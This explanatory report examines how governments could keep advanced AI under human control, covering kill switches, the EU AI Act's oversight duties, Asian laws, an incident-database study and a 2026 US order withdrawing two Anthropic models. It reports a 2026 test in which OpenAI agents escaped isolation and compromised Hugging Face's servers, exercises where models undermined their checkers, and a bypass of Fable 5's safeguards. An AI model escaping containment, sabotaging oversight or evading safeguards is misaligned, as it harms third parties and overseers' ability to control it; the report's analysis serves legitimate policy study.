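# Keeping advanced machines under human control: regulation, kill switches and their costs

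## What losing control to machines means, and what governments could do about it

Human control of a machine is people's ability to direct, correct or stop it. For most machines this has never been much of a political question, because someone nearby can switch them off, as a lathe operator can, and knows when to do so. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is harder to control because the systems run on computers far from the people they affect, act faster than anyone can follow, and in some tests have worked around the limits their operators set. Governments and researchers have proposed remedies ranging from a compulsory human supervisor to a legal power to order a system off. Many of these are called "kill switches", a term for any arrangement that lets people halt a machine in operation. For AI, this usually means a set of technical and organisational measures rather than a single button.

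### Control and autonomy

Human autonomy is a person's ability to form and act on their own choices without something else steering or overriding them. It is easy to confuse with control, but a person can have one without the other.

A driver whose cruise control keeps accelerating after she presses the brake has lost control of a machine. Nothing has tampered with what she wants, which is to slow down. Now take a man who opens a video app for five minutes and looks up two hours later, having watched whatever a recommendation system picked for him. He could have closed the app at any moment, so his control of it is intact. The doubt is about his autonomy. (Engineers also call a machine "autonomous" when it works with little supervision, which has nothing to do with human choice.)

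A kill switch helps people keep control of a machine but does very little to protect their autonomy. Some devices, such as brain implants, raise both problems, because somebody must be able to stop the implant and that person may not be the wearer.

### Sudden and gradual loss

In a sudden loss of control, a system acts against its instructions and its operators cannot regain control in time. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), describes a case from July 2026, when the AI company OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. The test used about 1,200 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as code, browsers and outside services. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, where about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that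 hosts AI models. Hugging Face, rather than OpenAI, detected and stopped the intrusion, without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Control can also be lost gradually, as people and institutions come to depend on machines and, step by step, stop deciding things themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest statement of this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well at present partly because of deliberate action, such as voting or choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without people. Wages make up about 60% of the United States economy and consumer spending about 70%. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, whereas states that live on oil revenue have less need to listen to their people.

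If AI takes over most of the work, institutions depend less on people. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses ground to competitors that don't, and armies and ministries face the same pressure. One part of society also can't easily make up for people's loss of influence in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, for example, people can afford food but rely on a government that no longer needs them.

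A shutdown mechanism works far better against sudden loss of control than against gradual loss. When an agent breaks into another firm's servers, people can identify the system and the wrong, and there is a moment at which to act. Kulveit and colleagues stress that gradual loss can continue while each AI system does exactly what its instructions specify. A bank might, for example, hand lending to a model and let its loan officers go over ten years. The off-switch would still work, but nobody would use it because the bank could no longer lend without the model.

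It is less clear how seriously to take the gradual scenario. The argument rests on incentives and historical analogy. Its proponents offer no measurement of how far the process has gone, though they list things that should be measured, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume technical progress in AI will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That is a weakness, since a society in serious disorder might not keep building data centres on schedule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a different course, in which smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until one critical event causes a catastrophe. Even then, much of the remedy is to manage how AI enters society and make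 sure people can still meet their basic needs, neither of which a kill switch would do.

### From Wiener to the European Parliament

In 1960, long before today's advanced machines existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, highlights the two passages that have aged best. In the first, a machine that plays war games may win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for winning differ from what the country wants. The second retells the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom carries water until it nearly drowns him. In both stories the machine does what it was set to do, but too well and too fast, and a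 person who cannot follow its strategy will probably be late to switch it off.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up certain lines of research altogether. His *Wired* essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy feared that these technologies, unlike nuclear weapons, would not require scarce materials or the resources of a large government. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid replied that he had tunnel vision, because he ignored the social forces that shape how people take up a technology. The legal scholar John McGinnis later argued that no government could verify that others had stopped AI research, because it is easy to hide and has many harmless uses.

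By 2017 the proposals had moved from research to product design. The European Parliament (2017) adopted a resolution on robotics whose annex contains a model "licence for designers". Under the licence, designers should integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" that are "consistent with reasonable design objectives". That last phrase greatly qualifies the recommendation, and the annex does not define it. The licence also includes a separate instruction to take human autonomy into account. None of this was directly binding. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein*, a commentary in the legal trade press, described the proposed charter as soft law and its code of conduct for researchers and designers as voluntary.

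### What governments could require

Current proposals fall into five families, which differ mainly in when they take effect.

Human oversight rules put a person in charge of a system while it runs. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. Audits and pre-release approval come earlier. In an audit, an outside body checks a developer's safety claims. Under pre-release approval, a developer may not release a model until a public authority permits it. The United States has so far kept to voluntary versions of these measures. According to Perez, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026 directs officials to design a scheme under which developers could give the government early access to new models, but that section of the order does not authorise compulsory approval. The accord that six technology companies signed at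 the White House that September recommends outside auditors but does not mention halting a system.

The family of measures closest to the popular idea of a kill switch includes shutdown capability, a company's duty to be able to stop its system, and shutdown orders, binding instructions from a public authority to limit, suspend or stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create both. Some countries already have a version in law. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, obliges developers and providers to respond to a serious incident by fixing, suspending or recalling the system, and lets state agencies require a suspension. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Perez doubts that the Korean power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole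 government and no dedicated body supports its use. Of the forty AI-governance instruments he surveyed, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three (the EU, Korean and Vietnamese laws) apply to a system already in operation.

Controls on chips would act on the hardware, for example through processors that stop working unless someone periodically renews their authorisation. The last group of rules covers devices joined to the body, and has to protect both the wearer's autonomy and someone's ability to switch the device off.

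There are serious objections to such rules. Their drawbacks are certain and immediate, while the disaster they guard against may never happen. Patients and workers who would have gained from a delayed product lose out without ever learning of it. A small firm needs much the same compliance department as a giant one, so the rules shelter the largest developers from competition. Those developers also have the lawyers to shape the rules in their own favour, which economists call regulatory capture. And because the rules slow a country's own companies but not foreign ones, the country may end up relying on machines that foreigners control.

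The inventor Ray Kurzweil made an early version of the point against Joy when he asked whether society should tell millions of cancer patients that it was cancelling bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. Kulveit and colleagues support limits on AI but accept that these will often sacrifice value, and that the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. If only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such limits will serve mostly as stopgaps.

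### How a hosted model runs, and where it can stop

Whether any of these measures could work depends partly on how models are made and run. A developer trains a model by adjusting a huge set of numbers until its outputs improve. These numbers, called the model weights, are the finished product, and anyone with a copy can run it. The weights do nothing until they are run, so the developer, or a cloud company working for it, loads copies onto servers with specialised processors. A user's request travels over the internet to one of these servers, which checks the user's account and then runs the weights on the text to produce an answer, a step called inference. Blocking an account cuts off one user, while stopping inference on every server cuts off everyone. Neither measure prevents the use of an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, because other people can run their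 own copies.

An agent adds an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests. When a user asks a model to send an email, the model only produces text requesting it. The separate program, which holds the password to the mail account, reads the request, sends the message and reports the result to the model, which then produces the next request. Perez concludes that output in which a model resists its own shutdown accomplishes nothing until a program executes it, and that people can stop that program by conventional means, such as revoking a password or cutting a connection.

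He identifies six places where somebody could halt a running agent. Each leaves something going.

| Where | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Ends new output | Instructions already issued may still take effect | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Removes a tool from the agent | The program may retry or find another route | The business deploying the agent |
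| The server running the agent's program | Stops the program | Someone can start it again elsewhere | Deploying business or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | Stops the model answering | The program runs on, with tool requests already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Denies computing power | Present export controls govern buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
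| The power supply | Shuts off the equipment | Effects elsewhere remain, and logs may be lost | Utility or data centre |

The list leaves out other places to intervene, such as the shared store of software components through which the agents passed messages in the July incident. No existing instrument covers that store. Halting a system at any point also cannot recall a payment or an email that has already been sent.

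### Five questions about any stop

Perez argues that the hard part of stopping a machine is institutional, and he asks the same four questions about every arrangement. What can people technically stop, how quickly, and what damage would the stop itself cause? Who may stop the machine? What evidence is enough to justify stopping it? And whose knowledge counts in that decision, an engineer's, a regulator's or a bystander's?

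All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator. Anyone may press the red button, the danger is visible, and pressing the button takes no expertise. Yet in February 2026, when a man fell and his clothing caught in an escalator at Davis station near Boston, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but they suggest that having good answers to the four questions is not enough. A chemical plant is harder to stop safely because an abrupt halt can itself cause an explosion or a toxic release, and only trained operators know the safe order of steps.

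The power to stop an AI agent is divided among the developer, the business using it and the cloud operator, each of which can stop only a part. The regulated firm often judges for itself whether the evidence has crossed the line, and most of what anyone knows about the model comes from that firm. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which he kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible in principle, harms such as deepfakes and fraud mostly lacked clear legal authority for one, while vehicles, robots and agents mostly lacked the technical means. Machine coding of incident reports is imprecise, so the percentages deserve some caution. The difference still matters for policy, because a new legal power does not help if no one can physically halt the system.

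A fifth question is how operation resumes. A company under an order with no end date has in effect lost its product, and a regulator with no test for restarting will face pressure to lift the order as soon as customers complain. Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a return to service or on what evidence. He proposes that emergency orders to the firms running the infrastructure expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary. Each order would also state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them.

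## The EU's duty of human oversight and its stop button

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, includes a stop button as one small part of a sequence of duties. These fall first on the company that designs a system, then on the organisation that uses it, and finally on a national authority that can take it off the market. Most of these duties are not yet binding because the EU postponed the central ones in July 2026.

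### Which systems need one, and from when

The Act requires a stop button only in "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, in fields such as hiring, education, credit assessment, migration, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, a machine or a toy. Neither group includes a film recommender or an AI agent that books holidays, however capable the model inside it.

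The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2027 as the original date for the product rules.

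The delay is meant to give EU policymakers more time to produce the standards, tools and guidelines that businesses need in order to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It also temporarily spares those businesses the cost of compliance. The official reason has some force, because an engineer who must make a system halt "in a safe state" needs to know what that means for the system in question, and the Act does not define it. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, also found that the Act's operation depends on technical standards that are still incomplete. But the delay also lets companies sell hiring software in Europe for sixteen more months without the oversight features that the Act was written to guarantee.

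National authorities have had their enforcement procedure since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. For now they can enforce little against a hiring or credit system, because the procedure requires them to test it against the Act's requirements, and the main ones do not yet apply.

### The designer, the user and the authority

The Act calls the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, requires the provider to deliver the system in a form that lets the deployer's overseers understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and ignore or reverse that output in a particular case. The overseers must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". These requirements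 apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider considerable discretion. The provider may build an oversight measure into the product or specify one for the deployer to carry out.

The phrase "safe state" clearly fits an industrial press, which should not drop its ram when somebody cuts the power, but it fits software that ranks job applicants less well. If someone halts the software halfway through a batch, some candidates have a score and others have none, and it isn't clear whether that counts as a safe state.

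The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. Perez sees a weakness here because the deployer monitors the system against instructions the provider wrote, and gets no independent means of finding out what is wrong. The provider may also have published little safety information. Perez cites a 2025 index in which twenty-five of thirty deployed AI agents came with no internal safety results.

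Article 20 puts a parallel duty on the provider. Once a provider has reason to think its system breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system, and inform the deployers.

The market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, backs up both. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority orders the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. If the operator fails to do so, the authority imposes provisional restrictions and notifies the other member states, which have three months to object. Under Article 81, once the EU has found such a measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but are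 still dangerous. The authority can require the operator to remove the risk, but the measure does not automatically apply across the Union.

None of these provisions lets an authority press the stop button. Perez points out that an authority can act against a system in operation only because the Act's definition of "recall" includes disabling its use. An authority could set a deadline much shorter than fifteen days, but it would still have to complete an evaluation first. The power is therefore suited to defective products and would be of little use against an agent that is already breaking into a server.

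### General-purpose models

The rules differ for the general-purpose models on which many systems run. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that national authorities supervise the systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model and require its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Act uses the word "request" for these measures, but Perez reads a request as binding because a provider that ignores one risks a fine. The maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 3% of the company's yearly global turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, that is EUR 600 million.

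According to FPF, providers have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Withdrawing an open-weight model from the market does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

A voluntary code of practice adds a commitment to act before the Commission does. It names loss of control as a systemic risk, including the risk that people can no longer shut a model down. Companies that sign the code agree to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks are not acceptable. Perez notes that the signatory itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

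### A credit system that begins to fail

Suppose that in early 2028 a bank scores loan applicants with a system bought from a software company. An update makes the system treat a gap in earnings as a sign of unreliability and start rejecting women who have recently returned from maternity leave.

A woman who is refused a loan sees only her own case. The bank must tell her that it used a high-risk system and, if she asks, explain what part the system played. She can complain to the authority, which only has to take her complaint into account. A loan officer might see a dozen such cases in a month and reverse the ones that look wrong. Only someone who compared refusal rates before and after the update would see the pattern clearly. Article 26 does not specifically require that comparison, and it treats a bank as having met its monitoring duty if the bank follows the existing rules on how financial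 firms govern themselves.

The Act does not settle whether an officer who spots the problem may halt scoring at every branch herself or must first write to a committee. The provider must have supplied a way to interrupt the system, and the bank must have given its overseers "authority", but the bank is free to organise its own staff. Once the bank has reason to think that the system discriminates, however, it must suspend use and inform both the provider and the bank's financial supervisor, which is the relevant authority for banks under the European Commission's *Article 74*.

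That suspension covers one bank. If twenty others have installed the same update, their systems keep running until the software company takes corrective action and tells them, or until they notice the problem themselves.

The bank could freeze the applications already in the queue, have staff decide them by hand, or go back to the previous version of the software. Any of these might count as a safe state, and neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifies which one to use. A frozen application may be as bad as a refusal for a couple who must complete a house purchase by Friday. The two articles also do not require the bank to reopen applications it has already refused.

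If the bank suspended the system on its own initiative, the bank decides when to switch it back on. A sensible bank would first run the refused applications through the corrected version and compare the results, but the law does not require this. If the supervisor had imposed a provisional ban, it would have had to tell the Commission how long the ban would last. The Act gives the supervisor no test for deciding when the system is fit to return.

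If the bank has put its own name on the software or substantially modified it, the bank becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the duty to correct the system. The original developer must cooperate and give the bank reasonable technical access, but the Act ties that help mainly to certifying the product. Perez observes that the duty to act can therefore move to the party less able to stop the system.

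### Whether human overseers catch errors

Everything in the example depends on a person noticing that the machine is wrong, and there are good reasons to doubt that people do this reliably. Some show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is mistaken, while others overrule machines that are right. Attention also fades when someone watches a process that rarely needs them, which is mostly what an emergency overseer does. Perez takes these points from a 2024 paper by Sarah Sterz and colleagues on what makes oversight effective.

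Ben Green went further in a 2022 critique of forty-one policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded, in Perez's account, that these policies make the use of algorithms look legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot perform. If that is right, an oversight rule can do harm. An agency that would have hesitated to buy a flawed scoring tool may buy it because a caseworker will "review" the scores. When something goes wrong, the caseworker takes the blame. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price call a person in this position a "liability sponge", a term they borrow from earlier work on aviation.

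Some experimental evidence points the same way. In 2024 Joe Benton and colleagues ran exercises in which AI models tried to undermine the people checking them. On Perez's reading, the models succeeded as much because the evaluators grew inattentive and trusting as because the models were skilful. The exercises do not apply directly to a loan officer, who faces an ordinary faulty product rather than a deliberate saboteur, but the officer would probably grow inattentive too.

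The Act addresses much of this criticism. Article 14 names automation bias and requires systems to reach the deployer in a form that helps overseers stay aware of it. It also calls for suitable interface tools, and Article 26 calls for training and support. If a tired clerk approves scores she does not understand, that is evidence that her employer has broken these rules, but it does not show that the rules cannot work. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. Crootof and her co-authors don't propose removing the human either, but want lawmakers to decide first what the person is for and then regulate person and machine together.

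The reply is weakest on workload. An officer who reviews 200 scored applications in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Training does not give her more time, and the Act sets no limit on the number of cases. It requires "necessary support", which a court may one day interpret generously, but an employer who bought the system to save staff time has an incentive to interpret it narrowly. Officers who have learned about a bias can also still be influenced by it.

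A machine can also be stopped without relying on a vigilant person. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that halts itself and then calls a human, and he notes that certified flight-control systems can already overrule the pilot. The bank's software could similarly pause whenever the refusal rate for any group moved outside a set range. Article 14 allows such built-in measures, and they would probably do more good than another training course against slow statistical failures like the one in the example.

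### What usually happens when AI causes harm

In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that Perez analysed, nothing stopped the harmful system. The incidents come from the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified them independently, and Perez left out cases in which AI was incidental to the harm.

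In the 241 cases where something stopped the system, a technical cut-off inside it accounted for only 32 stops, the fewest of any type. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, public agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. In 340 of the cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and did not, which fits the pessimistic view of human overseers. The figure of 340 is uncertain, because the two models often gave different answers about whether a stop had been available or merely possible, and Perez counted it as available when no other rule settled the matter.

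The 80% figure also calls for caution. People report disasters to the database far more often than they report prevented ones. Withdrawing a product after it has done damage also doesn't count as a stop. After a security robot knocked over a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the case still counted as "no stop". The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the classification in five.

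In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent, and Perez attributes 506 of these gaps to a lack of legal authority. Many of the 506 result from his coding rule that automatically classed deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps. Claude cited this rule in 331 cases. Recoding all of those as technical gaps would lower the legal share from 80% to about 28%. That is an extreme assumption, and Perez is open about the rule, but the 80% figure reflects deepfakes more than AI in general.

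The finding is more convincing for the kinds of system that the AI Act regulates. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years to predict reoffending. Its errors and racial skew were well documented, and switching it off would have been technically trivial. Yet the courts that heard challenges to it did not halt it, and no other body intervened. In Europe, Articles 79 and 82 would give an authority the power to act in such a case. The Act seems to help stop machines mainly through this power, and very little through the stop button.

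### Korea, China and Vietnam

Perez surveyed forty instruments and found seven with binding stopping requirements: the AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and a Californian statute on labelling AI content. He counted as a stopping requirement any public power to order a halt, any private duty to carry one out, and any requirement to build in the capacity to halt.

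The count of seven out of forty makes the gap look larger than it is, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, all addressing much the same problem, and another nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks, most of them voluntary. Without those two groups, the count is seven out of eighteen. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as the one that lets a Texas agency suspend a driverless vehicle's authorisation. Perez's conclusion that the law on stopping AI is thin still holds for laws written specifically for AI.

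The Asian laws differ from the EU's mainly in how directly the state can act.

| | Who can require a stop | What triggers it | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | National authority, after an evaluation | A breach of the Act, or a risk despite compliance | The system's sale, or its use through a recall |
| Korea | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The technology or service |
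| China | Regulators, usually after an order to correct | Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | The service |
| Vietnam | The competent state agency, when necessary | A serious incident | The system |

Korea's power is the only one of the four aimed at imminent physical danger, but a company with "good cause" may refuse the request. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. That law mentions emergency shutdown only once, in a provision to fund research into how it might work, which suggests that the older power has little practical effect.

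China's rules are mainly about content. A provider that discovers illegal material must stop generating and transmitting it. Rules for human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, also require the provider to limit or stop the service when it discovers a major security threat, and to keep the records. No other instrument in the survey requires a company to preserve evidence when it stops a service.

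Vietnam's agencies do not have to wait for the company to fail first, as a European authority generally must. The Vietnamese law also covers the transitional period, which delay has made long in the EU. Systems already in use have twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance, but in the meantime the state can request the suspension of any system it determines is at risk of causing serious harm.

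## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led to the worldwide withdrawal of two Anthropic models within hours. The department had no law for stopping AI systems, so it used export law. In Europe, an authority must evaluate an AI system before ordering it off the market.

### From release to return

The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This makes it valuable to both defenders and attackers of computer networks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyberdefence. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

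Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to have a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, including its own foreign staff. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date.

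Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality as each request came in, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had roughly ninety minutes to comply. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) could still use Fable 5 more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived. He ran a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute, and it replied normally until 9:59 pm, then returned an error message recommending an older model.

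Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Neither change applied to Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work.

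### The dispute over the bypass

The government has never officially published the letter of 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days later, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review. In the letter, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave no facts to support this.

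David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, gave a fuller version of the government's case, which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to make a cyberweapon usable and described the export order as a reluctant last resort.

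Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, meaning one that unlocks a single specific behaviour. Nobody had found a universal bypass for Fable 5, which would have unlocked a whole class of dangerous behaviours. The flaws the model had found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested a range of other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. More than eighty cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to the Miami Herald.

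Anthropic's tests are good evidence about Amazon's report, though the company was testing its own product. They are weaker evidence about what officials should have done on 12 June, before anyone had run most of them. The safeguards on Fable 5 were the main barrier between the public and what Anthropic itself called the best model in the world at exploiting software. Officials who learned of one flaw in those safeguards three days after release couldn't easily tell whether there was a worse one.

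In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reported that he said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and, when asked about Amazon's chief executive, indicated that it did not rest on a phone call. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. Yet Anthropic says that researchers at the centre tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still leave a risk that officials won't accept, but an outsider would need to see the evaluation to know.

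The order also came while Anthropic was fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the order. In September Lutnick said that Anthropic had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). None of this proves that the order was a punishment, but the government could have defended it against that charge more easily if it had published its reasons.

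### What Executive Order 14,409 allows

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order on this kind of model. Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer could choose together.

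Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 can be read as authorising a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit to develop or release a model. The executive order therefore gave Lutnick no power to halt Fable 5. It also left in place any power he already had, because section 3(c) limits only section 3, and section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The voluntary framework was not yet due, because officials had sixty days to design it and only ten had passed.

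Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. A developer that hears this may not feel that handing over a model is voluntary. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so at the government's request and, according to Perez, under protest.

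### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective at once and without public consultation. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. It had not used one on an AI model before.

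Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities are public evidence of such a risk. But the order also covered civilians in countries that are not on the list, such as Canada.

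It is also doubtful that anything was exported. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but not its weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

The department's best reply may be that a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay is sceptical, because export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished computer program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some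 answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. He considers the department's authority plausible on its face. Even if he is right, going from controlling some answers to barring every foreigner from the whole model seems a large step.

### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That is probably the number who could have used it, since it had been out for only three days. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what customers lost, and the closest thing to a documented case is a lawsuit. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim of "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. MLex's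 *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the complaint called the model integral to building and operating Legion's platform. That seems unlikely after three days of public availability, unless Legion had access earlier. A plaintiff who wants an emergency ruling also has a strong reason to describe the harm in the strongest terms.

An abrupt stop will probably hurt people who did nothing wrong, many of whom never chose the model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns about software that automatically adopts the newest model, and about internal tools and agents that call it in the background. A company with such software could have moved to Fable 5 on the Tuesday and lost it on the Friday without anyone there making a decision.

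Suppose a payroll firm has an agent copying 50,000 employee records into a new database that Friday evening, deleting each one from the old database as it goes. The model stops responding after 30,000. Neither database is now complete, and the firm needs a complete one to pay people on Monday. If its software automatically switches to an older model, the job may finish without trouble, but the older model may handle some records differently, in ways nobody has tested. An hour's warning would have let the firm finish the batch or pause it cleanly, but the government gave customers none.

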